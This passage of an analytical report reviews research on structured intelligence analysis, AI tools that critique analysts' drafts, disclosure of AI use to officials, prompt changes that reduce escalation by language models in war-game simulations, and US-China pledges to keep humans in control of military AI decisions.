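The method has no step for base rates, so the analyst never has to ask how many earlier voyages like this one were exercises. It also treats each row of evidence separately. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that this discourages analysts from asking whether one item depends on another. A rival who knows the method can also manipulate the evidence in a row, for example by loading fuel and medical supplies out of sight.

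### What happened when analysts used it

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, learned the method in a half-day training session. All 50 then used twelve facts about a captured man, such as his language, to judge which of four invented tribes he belonged to. They knew how common each trait was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population. They could also assume that the man's answers were accurate because he had been given a truth serum.

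| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which facts best distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts were more thorough but no more accurate, and neither group did much better than guessing. Ignoring the population shares was a serious mistake. The right answer was the Conda, a hostile tribe, at 46 per cent probability. The published figures imply that the twelve facts alone fitted the Acanda, a much smaller hostile tribe, about equally well. An analyst who ignored the shares but otherwise reasoned perfectly would have estimated a nearly 70 per cent chance that the man came from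 a hostile tribe, when the correct figure was 54 per cent.

With about 25 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points. It also tested the method as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it, since just five of the trained analysts counted only inconsistencies. Agencies also change the method, as in a British defence handbook that tells analysts to score how probable each item of evidence would be under each explanation and add up the scores.

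Dhami and colleagues argue that a method which does not help with such a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a real one, where evidence may be missing or deceptive. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but Heuer also wanted analysts to think of explanations they had overlooked, and this problem supplied all four possible explanations. The analysts also did not start out favouring one tribe, whereas officials in a crisis often already have a theory they prefer.

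Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that among the same analysts, those trained in the method gave slightly less accurate probabilities. Correcting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by more than half. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability and again found no advantage from the method.

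In the tribe experiment, four of the five analysts who were consistent in scoring the evidence chose correctly, compared with nine of the 29 who were not. These numbers are very small, but the result may favour software, because a program can at least apply the same scoring rule to every item of evidence.

### Devil's advocates and written standards

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Israeli military intelligence created an office for this after the surprise attack of 1973, and the office still existed when Hamas attacked in 2023. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups using devil's advocacy made better business recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissenters improved a group's thinking more than people who had been told to disagree.

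A language model that an official has told to attack a plan is an appointed advocate of this kind, and colleagues may discount its objections for the same reason. Analysts can also question themselves. Dhami and colleagues cite 1984 research in which people became less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence after imagining how they would have responded if it had pointed the other way.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 after the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons, sets US standards for finished intelligence reports. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. They must also state the probability of an event separately from their confidence in that judgement. Britain adopted similar standards after Lord Butler's 2004 review of its own Iraq intelligence.

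The directive ties words to ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent. In the earlier worked example, one alarm raised the chance of an attack to 1.8 per cent. That may well justify an extra reconnaissance flight, but a minister who reads "almost no chance" may not order one. *Words or numbers?* argues that agencies should give numbers instead.

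A reviewer can tell from reading a report whether it meets most of the directive's requirements, but not whether its judgement is right. Language models make this old limitation more serious, because they can write a paragraph on alternative explanations in seconds. Such a paragraph used to be some evidence that an analyst had thought about the alternatives.

### Software that criticises a draft

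In 2023 IARPA began a programme to build software that comments on an analyst's draft without writing it. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to a grammar checker, except that it would check evidence and reasoning. The software would point to evidence the analyst had not considered, including contrary evidence, and help the analyst judge which explanation has the strongest support.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives the example of Curveball, an informant who invented nearly everything American agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. Analysts ignored or discounted contrary evidence, and nobody told policymakers about the signs that he was lying. With access to the files, software could have shown analysts the contrary evidence, but it could not have made them believe it or pass it on. IARPA planned nearly four years of work on such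 software, with a separate team to test whether it improves reports, but no results appear to be public yet.

Academic researchers have built similar tools. In one demonstration in *GroundWork* (2026), a language model searched five public assessments of the supply of rare-earth magnets for evidence on two opposed judgements. It recorded how each passage bore on both, in a table much like Heuer's. Neither judgement had good support, and much of the evidence described problems common to both. This is useful for an analyst to know before choosing a side, but nobody compared analysts with and without the tool.

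*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews the research and distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. Verified intelligence lets a reader trace every claim to a source and see where sources disagree. Its confidence levels are sound, and an analyst has checked it for errors and planted material. No paper in the review showed a language model fully meeting this standard, and none measured whether people made better decisions with the help of such systems.

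### Telling a minister that a machine was involved

In a 2022 study of intelligence analysts working with machine learning, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, raised the problem of how much technical detail about the software would give analysts an appropriate level of trust, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*.

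For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) consulted 30 analysts and officials and ran an exercise in which 16 senior British officials received invented output from a classifier during a threat to an election. The officials were more willing to trust AI to detect an event than to explain its cause, and they trusted it more when other kinds of intelligence agreed with it. Such agreement should reassure them only if the other intelligence did not come from the same data.

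Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for the limits of AI, a rule on when a report must disclose that AI was used, and short expert briefings before major decisions. Readers would get a plain summary and could ask for technical details. They based these proposals on what officials said they wanted. The exercise had no comparison group, and the officials knew researchers were watching, so the study cannot show whether disclosure improves decisions.

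The label's wording needs testing because a label may make readers discount good intelligence, as some experts may have done in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment. PNNL, a US government laboratory, says it is still unclear how analysts use uncertainty estimates from AI models, and has proposed a study to find out.

### Safeguards before anyone acts

Hughes and colleagues warn that a first machine report of an imminent attack could still influence a minister's fears after analysts have judged the risk to be lower. To limit this, analysts can write down their own estimate before they see the machine's. This also lets the agency track whether the analysts or the machine have been more accurate.

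Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2021 on 199 people who received a program's advice about healthy meals. Participants accepted bad advice less often when the design made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer, than when it showed the advice with an explanation. They also liked those designs less. Answering first protects people only partially, because everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing any advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer. An analyst who has already given a figure may also stick to it when the machine is right.

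To catch hallucinations, staff need to trace each claim to its origin. This check stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, though belatedly. An agency could measure how well its staff do this by planting false claims in practice reports and counting how many they catch. But tracing shows only that a source made a claim, not that the claim is true. Curveball's reports accurately recorded his false statements.

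There were about a hundred of those reports, so an analyst who counted reports instead of sources would have thought the confirmation was overwhelming. This mistake is common. Sami Yousif and colleagues found in 2019 that several articles repeating one original source persuaded people about as much as articles drawing on several sources. Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues reported in 2022 that people gave more weight to separate sources when the experiment made it clear that the sources were independent. So it would probably help to list the original sources at the top of a report and group every article or summary under the source it came from. The participants in these studies were not intelligence analysts, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

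A permanent label on exercise data addresses the error of 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on live screens. Engineers can test this without a psychological experiment, by sending labelled data through the whole system and checking whether the label still appears on every display. They should also test any language model that writes summaries, since a summary can omit the word "exercise" while still reporting the missiles. The system must not hide labelled data, because a hacker could then conceal a real attack by adding the label.

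Training has a mixed record. Half a day of training in Heuer's method did not make analysts more accurate, but Dhami and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Carey Morewedge and colleagues in which one session with a video game reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. This bias is the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and the game measured it in each player, explained it and gave personal feedback. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues later found that graduate students who had already had such training were less likely to choose the biased answer to a business case based on the space shuttle Challenger's launch. The students did not know the case was being used to test them.

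Hughes and colleagues want training to build decision-makers' trust in assessments that use AI, but a minister who already trusts a poor system too much needs training that reduces that trust. Officials would learn when to rely on a system by practising with one that is sometimes wrong and then seeing the correct answers.

The last safeguard is a fixed point at which officials must reconsider before taking a step they cannot undo. They should decide in advance what they expect to know by then. In 1940, for example, observers could have agreed to reconsider at the point where the route to Norway parted from the route to the Atlantic. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people were less likely to keep putting money into a failing product if they had set a minimum target beforehand. Military decisions differ because a rival may attack during the pause.

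### Instructions that calm a model

A government can also try to make the model itself more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter had a small model, Mistral 7B, play all eight countries in a simplified version of Rivera's simulation. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They changed either the model's instructions or its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, and ran each version ten times.

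| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | 8% |
| Model told to write privately about balancing goals and risks | 28% |
| Model told to write privately about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The summary included a reminder that rivals might misinterpret the model's actions or feel threatened by its weapons. This instruction addressed misperception most directly, but it had the least effect. Making the model work through de-escalation before each move had a far larger effect. No country then used nuclear weapons, though tension still rose over the simulated two weeks.

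Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten runs of one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion. All eight countries also received the calming instruction, whereas a real government can give it only to its own model. Most importantly, the score measured how violent the countries were, not how well they understood each other or whether they achieved their goals. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate will probably find them, whether the rival is frightened or about to attack. The instruction may reduce needless escalation but may also make the model miss real hostility, and an official who uses it should know that the prompt is partly why the model recommends restraint.

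### Arrangements between the United States and China

All these checks work inside one government. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

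A communication channel could help after an accident. If an American drone's software malfunctioned and the drone fired on a Chinese ship, Washington could say so before Beijing concluded that the attack was deliberate. But an attacker would also call its first shot an accident, so Washington would need to back up its message, for example by grounding similar drones. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

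By the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency was vaguer, saying Xi had urged the two countries to work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

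If both governments kept the promise, each could assume that a person had decided on any major attack by the other, which would remove one of the puzzles that troubled the experts in the Taiwan workshop. But neither can verify that the other is keeping it, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a program gave an order. A government that wrongly trusted the promise might mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The agreement also does not prevent a person from making a decision based on false information.

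### The time that checks take

The obvious objection to these checks is that a crisis leaves no time for them. Hughes and colleagues accept that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the software saves. REASON's manager, Steven Rieber, said analysts often lack the time to set their work aside for a structured method, according to SC Magazine's *Novel AI for better intel reports under development at IARPA*. Delay can also be dangerous, because a government that waits for certainty about a landing may not act until the troops are ashore.

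An agency can partly address this by checking only the reports that matter most. Suppose it produces 1,000 AI-assisted reports a month, and 20 of them could lead to a military move. If tracing the claims in a report takes three hours, checking all 1,000 takes 3,000 hours, but checking those 20 takes 60. Hughes and colleagues cite an American estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research, so an agency could spend a little of that time on checking. But somebody has to recognise the 20 reports in advance, and a report answering a routine question about a ship's cargo may not have looked like one of them.

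Some checks require almost no work during the crisis because people do it beforehand. Engineers can label exercise data, trainers can run practice sessions, and analysts can look up base rates in quiet months. Writing down an estimate before looking at the machine's takes a minute. When a ship's captain has only minutes to decide, nobody can trace sources or convene a second team, so the check has to be on the screen already, like the altitude display that Fogarty recommended after the Vincennes shootdown.
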